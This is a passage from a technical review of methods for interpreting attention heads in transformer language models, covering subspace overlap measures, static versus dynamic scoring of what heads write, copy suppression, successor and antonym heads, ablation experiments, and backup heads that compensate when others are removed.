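Some methods give up interpreting individual directions and compare the whole subspaces that heads read from and write to. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, mentioned above for its comparison of heads in GPT-2 Small, measures the overlap between two subspaces by a series of angles. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so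 on. The projection kernel is

PK = Σ_i cos²θ_i

For two heads of width 64, PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the subspaces share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 10. Two random subspaces in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small have an expected PK of 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

The composition score, an older measure by Elhage and colleagues, multiplies the weight matrices of an earlier and a later head and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. It gives more weight to strong directions, so two heads that share one very strong direction can score highly even if they have little else in common. PK counts every direction equally. Neither choice is always better, because a single strong direction may be enough for one head to influence another.

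The researchers tested both measures on 36 heads in GPT-2 Small that already had labels, most of them from Wang and colleagues' study of repeated names. They ranked pairs of heads by overlap and scored how well the top of the ranking picked out labelled heads, with 1 being perfect. Since a quarter of the model's 144 heads had labels, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. For connections from an earlier head's output to a later head's queries, PK scored 0.45 and the composition score 0.23. For connections to keys, PK again scored 0.45 and the composition score 0.35. For connections to values, PK scored only 0.29, while two other similarity measures scored above 0.4.

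PK therefore worked worst for the connections that matter most to chains of OV circuits, in which one head passes on what another has written. The test also counts only links between heads involved in one task as correct, so a high-ranking pair of unlabelled heads counts as an error even if the heads work together in another task.

PK led to one new head-specific hypothesis, that head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small might pass information along at the same position. The head overlapped strongly with many earlier heads on its reading side and with many later heads on its writing side. Its attention patterns supported the hypothesis, since each position attended mostly to itself. The weights alone can't show whether this relay matters, because the residual stream carries information forward even without the head.

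To interpret what a head writes, the researchers also looked for vocabulary tokens whose unembedding vectors lay close to the head's output subspace. For head 6 in layer 10, many of these tokens were about politics. But a token can lie close to this subspace whether the head raises or lowers its logit, and its closeness doesn't depend on the input, so the researchers say it isn't obvious whether this head makes political words more likely. They tested only models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and they note that shared key and value weights, common in recent models, complicate the comparison.

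### Whether a head is the right unit

All these methods interpret heads individually, but training doesn't confine each function to one head. Several heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so together they can perform a function that none of them performs alone.

Suppose that two heads both attend fully to "Monday":

| | Sunday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
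| Second head | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Each head counts as a miss in a top-1 successor tally, since the first ranks Sunday highest and the second ranks Wednesday highest, but their sum ranks Tuesday clearly first. A researcher could look for such cases by adding the tables of heads in the same layer before counting, although how much to weight each table depends on how strongly that head attends to the token.

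*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a method that doesn't assume that functions follow the boundaries between heads. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

This resembles a singular value decomposition, but there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and they need not be perpendicular. The researchers find the pieces by training, which aims to make the model need as few of them as possible on any input, so that removing the others in any combination barely changes its output. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changes the output most.

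The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which produced about 10,000 active subcomponents. The model needed about 205 of them on average at each position. Many of the subcomponents had recognisable roles. One subcomponent of a value matrix responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another mainly to words about time, such as "December" and "2002".

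In the second layer, the query and key subcomponents typically had weights in several heads, and none belonged to a single head. This alone is weak evidence that the heads work together, because a weight can be present without affecting the output. The researchers therefore studied how the layer attends to the previous token. One head does this most strongly and would normally be called a "previous-token head". But when they removed a single query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that normally attended there. Removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

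This is good evidence that an attention behaviour can span several heads, but it concerns the QK circuit. The value and output subcomponents also had weights in several heads, but the OV circuits of the heads that attend to the previous token could still have separate functions, given the weak evidence mentioned earlier that they read from distinct subspaces. A head's OV circuit also has a natural boundary that its subcomponents lack, because the head uses one set of attention weights for everything it writes. The head may therefore remain a useful unit for a tally even when several heads share the mechanism that directs their attention.

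The decomposition is also incomplete. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents that the method had marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. They also ran an adversarial search to see how much removing subcomponents marked as unnecessary could change the model's predictions. The divergence from the original's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of the search, but 25 after 160 steps, when the predictions had almost nothing in common. Some of the subcomponents marked as unnecessary must therefore still matter in combination.

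## Whether heads write what their weights predict

A score computed from a head's weights alone is based on the assumptions that the head attends fully to one token and reads a simplified vector for it. Neither assumption holds exactly in a running model. Researchers can test the score by running the model on text and counting the tokens the head promotes.

### Static and dynamic scores

Elhelo and Geva made this comparison for every head in five of their six models. They put each source token into four short prompts. With "England" as the source token, these read "This is a document about England", "No England means no", "The story of England contains" and "When I think about England I think about". They took the head's output y_s at the source token, multiplied it by U and checked whether the target was among the k highest tokens. The dynamic score is the share of pairs that pass:

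φ*_R(h) = (1 / |D_R|) · Σ_(s,t)∈D_R 1[t ∈ topk(y_s U)]

The pairs and the value of k are the same as for the static score, so only the vector being ranked differs. As a control, Elhelo and Geva also computed the dynamic score with the head's attention restricted to the source token. This gives three vectors to compare:

- static: ê_s W_OV
- dynamic, restricted attention: x_s W_OV + b_V W_O
- dynamic, in context: Σ_j α_j x_j W_OV + b_V W_O

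Here ê_s is the effective embedding of the source token, and x_s is the vector the head reads at that token when the model runs. If the restricted score differs from the static one, the effective embedding is a poor substitute for x_s, or the value bias b_V matters. If the in-context score differs from the restricted one, the cause is attention to other tokens. The control does not remove all context, because earlier layers may have added information about the preceding words to x_s.

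The table gives the correlation across heads between the static score and each dynamic score, for seven relations in two models.

| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, restricted | Llama-3.1 8B, in context | Pythia 6.9B, restricted | Pythia 6.9B, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Copying | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
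| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With restricted attention, most correlations are high. The effective embedding therefore seems good enough to identify what a head writes from a token, even for heads many layers after the first MLP. The weakest results often come from relations that no head performs well. For "work to location", with pairs such as (chef, kitchen), the best head in Llama-3.1 8B has a static score of only 0.10, or about five hits out of 48, so a few chance hits can change the ranking of heads. But homophones reach a correlation of 0.85 in the same model, even though their best score is only 0.08.

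Context matters much more in Pythia and GPT-2 xl than in the Llama models, and more for copying than for capitals. In GPT-2 xl, the correlation for copying falls from 0.95 to 0.65, possibly because a word rarely follows itself. After "This is a document about water", promoting "water" again would usually be wrong, so a copying head may have learned to attend elsewhere at that point. This wouldn't explain why Llama-3.1 8B shows almost no fall, but only two of its heads pass the 15% cut-off for copying and three for name copying, so its results depend heavily on where a few heads attend in these prompts.

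### What the correlation can show

Only 70 of Llama-3.1 8B's 1,024 heads have a static score above zero for name copying, and only 143 heads in Pythia 6.9B do. Most of the points in these correlations therefore have a static score of zero, so a handful of heads with high scores can determine the result.

Suppose 997 of 1,000 heads score zero on both measures. The other three have static scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and dynamic scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The static score ranks these three heads in the reverse of their dynamic order, but the correlation across all 1,000 heads is still 0.81 because both measures separate the same three heads from the rest.

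A high correlation between static and dynamic scores is good evidence that the weights identify roughly the right heads, because the correlation would be near zero if heads with high static scores usually wrote something unrelated. It is weaker evidence about how well any one of those heads performs the relation. It also doesn't measure how high the dynamic scores are, since halving all of them would leave the correlation unchanged.

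Elhelo and Geva report p-values below 10⁻¹²⁷ for Llama-3.1 8B, which show only that the two scores are related. Values this small suggest a sample of about 4,096 points, one for each head and prompt, rather than 1,024, one for each head. If so, each head appears four times with the same static score, so the points are not independent.

Both scores can also be wrong in the same way. A head that promotes the same ten capitals for every country gets the same undeserved hits whether it is scored on its weights or its output. The correlation tests whether the head writes what M predicts, but not whether "country to capital" is the right description of what it writes.

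A test on a smaller group of heads avoids the problem of the zeros. In GPT-2 Small, Elhelo and Geva found 15 name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified, even as backup heads, in their study of repeated names. All 15 had passed the cut-off. With attention restricted to the name, their static and dynamic scores had a correlation of 0.94. This is stronger evidence that the static score can also rank heads that perform the same relation, although the test covers only one relation in one small model.

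### Words that split into several tokens

Each row of M represents a single token, but many names and words span several. By the last token of a long country name, the model may have assembled the whole name, but that token's embedding represents only a fragment. A static score computed from single-token countries might therefore fail to predict what a head does with multi-token ones.

Elhelo and Geva tested whether static scores from single-token words also predict dynamic scores on multi-token words. They used new pairs for 11 relations in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, with the prompt "This is a document about" followed by the source word. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it was up to 0.13 lower but still at least 0.63.

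For capitals in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation in context was 0.89 whether the country's name was one token or several. The heads evidently respond to a representation of the country that doesn't depend on how the tokeniser splits its name. But the count of 53 includes cases where the static score predicted poorly even for single-token words. For copying in the same model, the correlation in context was 0.34 for single-token words and 0.32 for the others. The test shows that splitting a word usually reduces accuracy only slightly, whether that accuracy was high or low.

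### A head that copies names on some prompts

The prompt made a large difference for head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The head has a static score of 0.88 for name copying, so M predicts that the name itself will be the head's top output for about 116 of the 132 names in the dataset. Its dynamic score was only 0.23, or about 30 names, when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name. The dynamic score rose to 0.92 when Elhelo and Geva used a prompt that first demonstrated copying with "John->John; Donna->Donna;" and then gave the new name and another arrow.

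Both runs used the same weights. These determine what the head can write about a name, but whether it attends to the name enough to do so depends on the prompt. Someone who had read only the weights would have expected the head to copy names on every prompt, though a test on the first prompt alone would probably have led them to conclude that it doesn't copy names.

Low attention doesn't always cause a miss, because the dynamic score also depends only on rank. Suppose full attention to "Walt" would add 5 to the logit of "Walt", but the head gives the name only a tenth of its attention, so it adds 0.5. If the remaining attention goes to a position from which the head writes almost nothing, "Walt" still ranks first and counts as a hit. But if it goes to "document", where full attention would add 4 to the logit of "document", the head adds 3.6 to that logit and "Walt" is a miss. A head can therefore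 have a high dynamic score even when its output is very weak, as is also true of the static score.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, examined how attention and output size affect what heads write, using 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly. They projected vectors onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens two vectors shared. A head's output shared the most tokens with the values from the positions it attended to most. Only the few heads with the largest outputs shared many tokens with the summed output of their layer. Most heads may therefore write what their weights predict without noticeably changing which tokens the layer as a whole promotes.

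In one of Katz and Belinkov's examples, the prompt was "The capital of Japan is the city of". The top tokens of the two strongest heads in one layer were "Yamato", an old name associated with Japan, and "cities". That layer's attention raised the probability of "Tokyo" from below 1% to 25%, and Katz and Belinkov interpret "Tokyo" as the joint product of the two heads. A top-1 tally for capitals would count both heads as misses.

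### Copy suppression on real text

Short prompts cover few of the situations in which a head normally works. McDougall and colleagues instead tested head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They wanted to check their count from the weights, in which 84.70% of tokens were among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to them. They selected every pair of positions where the head gave the earlier token more than 10% of its attention, then computed the direct effect on the logits of what the head moved from that token. In 78.24% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed.

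The two percentages are close, but the static figure counts every token in the vocabulary once, while the figure from text counts common tokens many times. The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their", which make up a large part of any text despite being a tiny part of the vocabulary. If the head attended to them often, the figure from text could be much lower than the one from the weights.

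The result also depends on accepting any of the ten most suppressed tokens. In 42.00% of cases the attended token was among the ten but not first, which leaves about 36% in which it was first. McDougall and colleagues found that 90% of the time, the token that displaced it was a related form, such as "device" for "devices" or "Pier" for "pier". The head seems to suppress a word together with its variants, and a top-1 tally would have counted most of this as failure.

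None of this explains when the head attends to a word, which depends on its QK circuit. McDougall and colleagues built a table for this circuit as well. In the notation used here, it is

Uᵀ W_QK MLP₀(E)ᵀ

In the matrix of attention scores, each row is a token the model is about to predict and each column is a token the head could attend to. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest score in the row was for the token itself. The head apparently compares a prediction with the words already in the text, rather than merely matching similar vectors. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so similarity alone could have explained the high scores, but the match was much weaker when McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings on both sides.

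Together, the two tables explain copy suppression. The QK circuit directs attention to the earlier occurrence of a predicted word, and the OV circuit lowers that word's logit.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only the output that came from the 5% of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of it that lowered the attended token's own logit. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With both restrictions, the head kept 76.9% of its effect, relative to replacing its whole direct contribution with an average. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%. Restricting only which tokens it uses preserved 95.2%, so nearly all of its effect comes from words the model was about to repeat.

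The 76.9% comes with several qualifications:

- The same restrictions, applied separately, also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. The combined figure for this head was still the highest among the heads tested.
- The result depends on the measure. For the size of the change in loss at each position, regardless of direction, the figure is 45%.
- The test selected tokens by the running model's predictions, not by the QK table. When McDougall and colleagues computed attention only from the component of the residual stream that predicts each token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related word forms and fitting two extra numbers per token raised this to 61%.

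The weights therefore predict what this head writes more accurately than they predict when it writes, partly because the effective embedding works less well for attention. When McDougall and colleagues substituted this embedding for the head's real key input at important tokens, attention fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

### A successor head on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues asked what else a head does besides the function they had selected it for. They returned to L12H0, whose successor score is about eight times that of any other head in Pythia-1.4B. They took 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution with its average and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the next token.

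They sorted the cases where the head had helped by what it attended to and what came next. A case counted as succession if the next token was the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attended most. For example, the head helped to predict "15" after "14- and". Such cases accounted for 38.2% of the total loss that the head removed. Gould and colleagues found three other recognisable behaviours, which together made up about a third:

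- Acronyms: after "Microsoft Test Manager" and an opening bracket, the head raised the logit of "MT".
- Copying: the head attended to an earlier token that then occurred again.
- Greater-than: the next token came later in the same sequence as an attended token but was not its direct successor, as when "third" follows "first".

The remaining 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. When Gould and colleagues used outputs from other passages instead of an average, succession fell to 33% and the other three behaviours made up 10% or 11% each. Succession is the head's most important function by this measure, but it accounts for well under half of the head's usefulness. These shares cover only the positions where the head helped, not those where it made predictions worse.

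The weights contain evidence of some of this other behaviour, but the successor tally leaves it out. In the rows of M for "first" to "tenth", the head raises later items in the sequence more than earlier ones, which fits the greater-than cases. Acronyms are harder to find this way. A tally for first letters would count "T" as the correct output for "Test", so it could miss a head that promotes "MT".

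Gould and colleagues also tested whether this head matters most when a text requires counting. They collected 64 prompts with numbered or lettered lists, footnotes and citations, where the model had to supply the next label. In all 64, replacing this head's direct contribution reduced the correct token's logit more than replacing any other head's. This is strong evidence that the tally identified the right head, at least for lists.

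### When the token is not what the head responds to

Unlike the heads described so far, many heads in larger models do not respond mostly to recognisable tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an interactive tool for examining heads across a wide range of text and use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They study attention patterns and learned features rather than the token-to-token matrix, but several of their cases are relevant to what such a matrix could predict.

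Induction heads continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, the head attends to "B" and copies it. Researchers often search for these heads with an induction score, which measures how much a head attends to "B" in exact repetitions. Luger and colleagues found that this score misses middle-layer heads that work on inexact matches. In a rhyming poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because both words have an "ee" sound. Other heads matched words across languages, or matched "aunt" with "uncle".

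The inexact matching happened entirely in the QK circuit. Once the head attended to the line break, its OV circuit promoted another line break, as an ordinary induction head would. A copying tally might therefore identify this head even though the induction score does not, but it would not indicate that the head responds to rhyme.

Another head was already known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the ordinary text passages where it was most active contained such a question. Luger and colleagues found that in varied examples, including sentiment classification and dialogue, it copied whatever content the model had marked as relevant. They think this is probably a single behaviour but have not confirmed it. The OV circuit again did much the same thing each time, while the QK circuit accounted for the variety.

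Some heads have several unrelated behaviours. Luger and colleagues found that an early head, known from previous research for its role in tracking line width, also attended between the parts of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attention between year tokens was strong only for years from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this limit by trying different years in a fixed prompt, after the attention patterns and the feature analysis had not shown it. A tally could not have shown it either, because the head attends to the same token, "1", in every case.

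The most difficult case for a token table involves a passage about Zambia. One head attended from an "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation, and wrote Zambian features into the position of the "a". A later head responded to those features by attending strongly to the "a" from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", although the two words were unrelated. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The features affected where this head attended, but any OV circuit reading that position would receive them too. The row of M for "a" contains nothing about Zambia, so it could not predict what a head would write from there.

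## Removing the heads that the tally picks out

Dynamic scores measure whether a head writes what its weights predict, but the model may not depend on that output. If thirty heads promote "Paris" after "France", the model might still answer correctly with any one of them removed. Elhelo and Geva tested whether high-scoring heads matter by removing them and asking the model questions that depend on the relation.

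### Removing heads in order of their scores

Elhelo and Geva wrote a prompt for each of 13 relations. For capitals, the prompt is "The capital of [country] is". Most of the others begin with worked examples, such as "lovely-> lovelier; edgy-> edgier;", followed by a new word and an arrow. The words come from the same pairs as the tally. The model always picks its most likely token, and an answer counts as correct if it produces the target word.

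They then removed heads one at a time, from the highest tally score down, by setting their outputs to zero. They stopped when accuracy reached zero, when no heads with a score above zero were left, or after 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B). For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random from the rest of the model and averaged the results of five draws. After removing a relation's heads, they also tested the model on up to five other relations, called control tasks, to see whether the removal had damaged it more generally.

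The table shows selected results. The last column gives average accuracy on the control tasks before and after removing the relation's heads.

| Model and relation | Heads above the 15% cut-off | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing top-scoring heads | After removing random heads | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
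| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| GPT-2 xl, country to capital | 60 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, copying | 2 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 8 | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
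| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 3 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 12 | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.92 |

Pythia 12B named 31 of 32 capitals correctly when intact and none after the 75 top-scoring of its 1,440 heads were removed. Its accuracy on the control tasks did not fall. Removing 75 random heads instead made it miss less than one additional capital on average. For all ten relations tested in this model, removing the top-scoring heads lowered accuracy by at least 32% of its original value, while removing random heads lowered it by at most 13%.

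### What the removal tests

Elhelo and Geva zeroed each head's output only at the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In "The capital of France is", this is the position of "is", so the same heads' outputs at "France" stayed in place. The experiment therefore tests whether the heads bring the answer to the last position. If a head had already written "Paris" into the residual stream at "France", a later head with a low tally for capitals could still have carried it forward. The dynamic scores came from the heads' outputs at the country itself, so each experiment provides some evidence that the other doesn't.

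Of the 75 heads removed from Pythia 12B, only 31 passed the cut-off for capitals. The other 44 had scores above zero but below 15%, which means that each put the right capital among its top ten tokens for between one and four of the 32 countries. We therefore can't tell whether removing the 31 relation heads would have been enough to reduce accuracy to zero, or whether the low-scoring heads supplied many of the answers between them. Elhelo and Geva's tables give accuracy only at the end of each run, so they don't distinguish these cases. Removing heads 32 to 75 while keeping the top 31 would help to do so.

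The result supports the ranking of heads more than the cut-off. In Llama-3.1 8B, only two heads passed the cut-off for copying, yet removing the 150 highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.06. Copying probably did not depend on those two heads alone. The result for capitals in GPT-2 xl is clearer. The run ended after 38 heads because accuracy had reached zero. All 38 were relation heads, since 60 heads in this model pass the cut-off.

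Using the same countries for the tally and the test also favours the method, especially for low-scoring heads. A head that scores one hit out of 32 might promote "Sofia" after "Bulgaria" by accident. The method then selects this head for removal, and "Bulgaria" is one of the test questions. Choosing heads on half of the countries and testing on the other half would show whether the ranking identifies heads that promote capitals in general.

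The random heads are an imperfect comparison because they could come from any layer, while most relation heads lie in the middle and upper layers, and removing heads from different layers may do different amounts of damage. In Pythia 6.9B, removing random heads lowered accuracy on comparatives from 0.52 to 0.25, although removing the top-scoring heads lowered it to zero.

Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks whose relations shared fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads. If the same heads link countries to both their capitals and their languages, this rule excludes languages as a control for capitals. Unchanged accuracy on the control tasks therefore shows that the model still worked, but not that the removed heads were used only for capitals. Even with this rule, removing the heads for comparatives in Pythia 12B lowered average accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

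### Relations that survived the removal

The weakest results come from the Llama-3.1 models. Removing 35 heads from the 8B model and 154 from the 70B model left accuracy on pronouns at 0.98 in both. For English to Spanish, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.97 after 54 heads were removed, but this is only one more correct answer out of 34 and probably means nothing. The 70B model's accuracy on this task fell from 0.91 to 0.85, or two fewer correct answers.

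The pronoun result is harder to dismiss as noise because it rests on 257 nouns. The 70B model's tally may be a poor guide to what its heads do. For this relation, its static and dynamic scores correlated at only 0.57 when attention was restricted to the noun and 0.41 in context, among the lowest correlations in that model. But in the 8B model, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.79. Its high-scoring heads do promote pronouns, and the model could still do the task without them.

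The prompt may have made this possible. It begins with "mother-> she; father-> he; tribe-> they; actress-> she; apartment-> it;", so all four answers are already in the text and the model only has to choose between them. Heads that don't promote pronouns themselves, and so have a tally near zero, could carry the information needed for this choice to the last position, such as whether the noun refers to a woman. MLPs could then select the right pronoun.

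Llama-3.1 70B also kept most of its accuracy on several other relations. Removing 133 heads for languages lowered accuracy from 0.96 to 0.90. Removing 119 heads for the relation between words such as "tiger" and "animal" lowered it from 0.79 to 0.76, compared with 0.77 after removing random heads. But removing 205 heads for name copying lowered it from 0.99 to 0.05. The largest model thus depends heavily on its high-scoring heads for some relations and hardly at all for others, and the tally alone doesn't show which.

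### One antonym head at a time

Removing dozens of heads together doesn't show what each one contributes. The experiment with 54 pairs of opposites, published on an online forum, included a test of single heads. Its author scored every head in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters and judged from plots of the matrices that 11 of the models had antonym heads. In the other two, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the best heads promoted both members of a pair. In Pythia-1b, the best head mapped just over 60% of the words to their listed opposites.

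For the four models with the best antonym heads, the author then replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time. The test text listed the dataset's pairs on separate lines, such as "true false" and "hot cold", and the author measured how well the model predicted the second word of each pair. Replacing the head with the highest tally generally had a very large effect, and in two of the four models it had the largest effect of any head.

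This is much better than chance. If each model had 100 heads and the tally were unrelated to the effect of ablation, the top heads by each measure would coincide in two or more of four models about 0.06% of the time. Still, the evidence is limited because it comes from four models, all chosen for their high tallies, and from word pairs that were also used to select the heads.

The model also has to infer from earlier lines that the second word on each line is the opposite of the first, because the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. A head that recognises this pattern could have a low tally, because its output never promotes "cold" after "hot", and still have a large effect when ablated. The author suggests that the other important heads either helped to infer the pattern or worked together to compute the antonyms. A prompt such as "The opposite of hot is" would reduce the need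 to infer the pattern, although the antonym head would then depend on other heads to recognise the word "opposite".

The author also found that larger models tended to have higher best tallies, but the largest Pythia and GPT-2 models in the study scored lower than the next size down. This may be because larger models divide the work among several heads, in which case tallying or ablating single heads would underestimate the group.

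### Comparing the tally with known circuits

Researchers can also start from a task instead of the weights, finding the heads that matter for it and checking whether the tally picks out the same ones. Wang and colleagues list the heads that matter for one task in GPT-2 Small. On sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gave the correct name (here Mary) a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

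To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. Five heads in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. Three of them, called name movers, increased the logit difference in favor of the correct name, and two, called negative name movers, reduced it. The researchers computed copy scores from the weights only after identifying these heads. All three name movers scored above 95%, and the two negative name movers scored 98% on the reversed version, on which the average head scored 12%.

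Elhelo and Geva instead scored all 144 heads without using the sentences. Twenty-four heads passed the cut-off for name copying, including all three name movers. Both negative heads passed the cut-off for name suppression. A random choice of 24 heads would include all three name movers only 0.4% of the time.

Six of the 21 further heads were ones that Wang and colleagues had identified as backups for the name movers. The tally missed the other two of their eight backup heads, one of which Elhelo and Geva describe as a backup for the negative heads. Choosing 21 heads at random from those other than the name movers would have found about one of the eight.

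The comparison in GPT-2 Medium uses circuits that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick described in 2024 for two tasks, the one with two names and another in which the model has to give the colour of an object. They labelled the heads that copied the answer "mover" heads. Elhelo and Geva left five of them out of the comparison because they found no explanation of why these heads had the label when apparently more important ones did not. They report that all the others pass the test for name copying, along with 31 other heads. They also identified every head in a third circuit, for capital cities, along with 15 others.

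The tally finds nearly all the heads already known to copy names or supply capitals, but most of the heads it finds are not in the known circuits. The dynamic scores described earlier suggest that the remaining 15 name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small do copy names when they attend to them. A circuit for one type of sentence contains only the heads that are important for that type, so a head outside it may still be able to copy names.

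The circuit is also an imperfect standard. Keeping only its 26 heads preserved 87% of the model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently. Removing some of these groups made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the original logit difference. The full model must contain other heads that contribute to the task, at least when part of the circuit is missing.

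### How backup heads hide a function

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers together. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found that other heads had begun to write the correct name. Of the eight they selected, four resembled the name movers, and two attended to both names about equally and copied both. The last two mostly copied the wrong name in the intact model, one from its first occurrence and the other from its second.

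McDougall and colleagues attribute much of this to changes in attention. When the name movers have already written "Mary" into the residual stream, the backup heads attend less to "Mary" in the text. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it. Their OV circuits are the same in both cases, so a tally can identify them in the intact model even though they contribute little there.

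The negative heads, by contrast, attend more to "Mary" when the name movers have written it, and this attention lowers the logit for "Mary". Removing the name movers weakens this suppression, so the correct name recovers some of its lost advantage. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on these sentences to the two negative heads.

A made-up example shows how large the difference between a head's direct contribution and its ablation effect can become. Suppose that a model has one mover head, one backup and one negative head, and that their contributions to the logit difference are as follows:

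| | Mover | Backup | Negative head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 0.25 | −1.0 | 2.25 |
| Mover removed | 0 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Backup removed | 3.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Removing the mover alone lowers the margin for the correct name by 0.65, although the mover directly contributed 3.0. Removing the backup alone lowers it by 0.25. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Removing both lowers the margin by 2.65, compared with 0.9 for the two separate losses added together, and the wrong name then scores higher. A copy tally could be close to 100% for both heads, and it would be a better guide to what they can do than either single ablation.

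Removing heads in order of their tally scores partly avoids this problem. Backup heads that copy names also have high tallies for it, so they are on the same list as the heads they replace. In GPT-2 Small, a list of all the heads that pass the cut-off would include the three name movers and six of the eight backups. This may be one reason Elhelo and Geva saw such large drops after removing whole groups. The method doesn't help if the replacement works differently, for instance through an MLP. Such replacements could explain some of the weak results in Llama-3.1.

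Self-repair also occurs outside the task with two names. On ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found that the direct effect of head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M was often substantial but had no clear relationship with the change after ablation. They suggest that the rest of the model may repair the loss of this head almost completely.

It is unclear why models develop backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards networks that can work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda discuss another idea, that each layer makes a small correction to the current prediction. If so, later layers would have a larger error to correct when a head fails to supply the answer.

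### Zero or average

Wang and colleagues first tried replacing heads' outputs with zero and found the results noisy. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so setting that output to zero can disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the task.

They therefore used averages over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the information that the head was writing some name but removed which name it was. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little, because anything true of all of them, such as one name occurring twice, would have remained. Mean ablation depends on the choice of reference text, just as a tally depends on the choice of word pairs.

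Elhelo and Geva used zero ablation to get their result for capitals. Unlike mean ablation, zero ablation also removes any boost a head gives to the same capitals for every country. The fall to 0.00 therefore doesn't show whether the removed heads matched countries with their capitals or only made capitals in general more likely.

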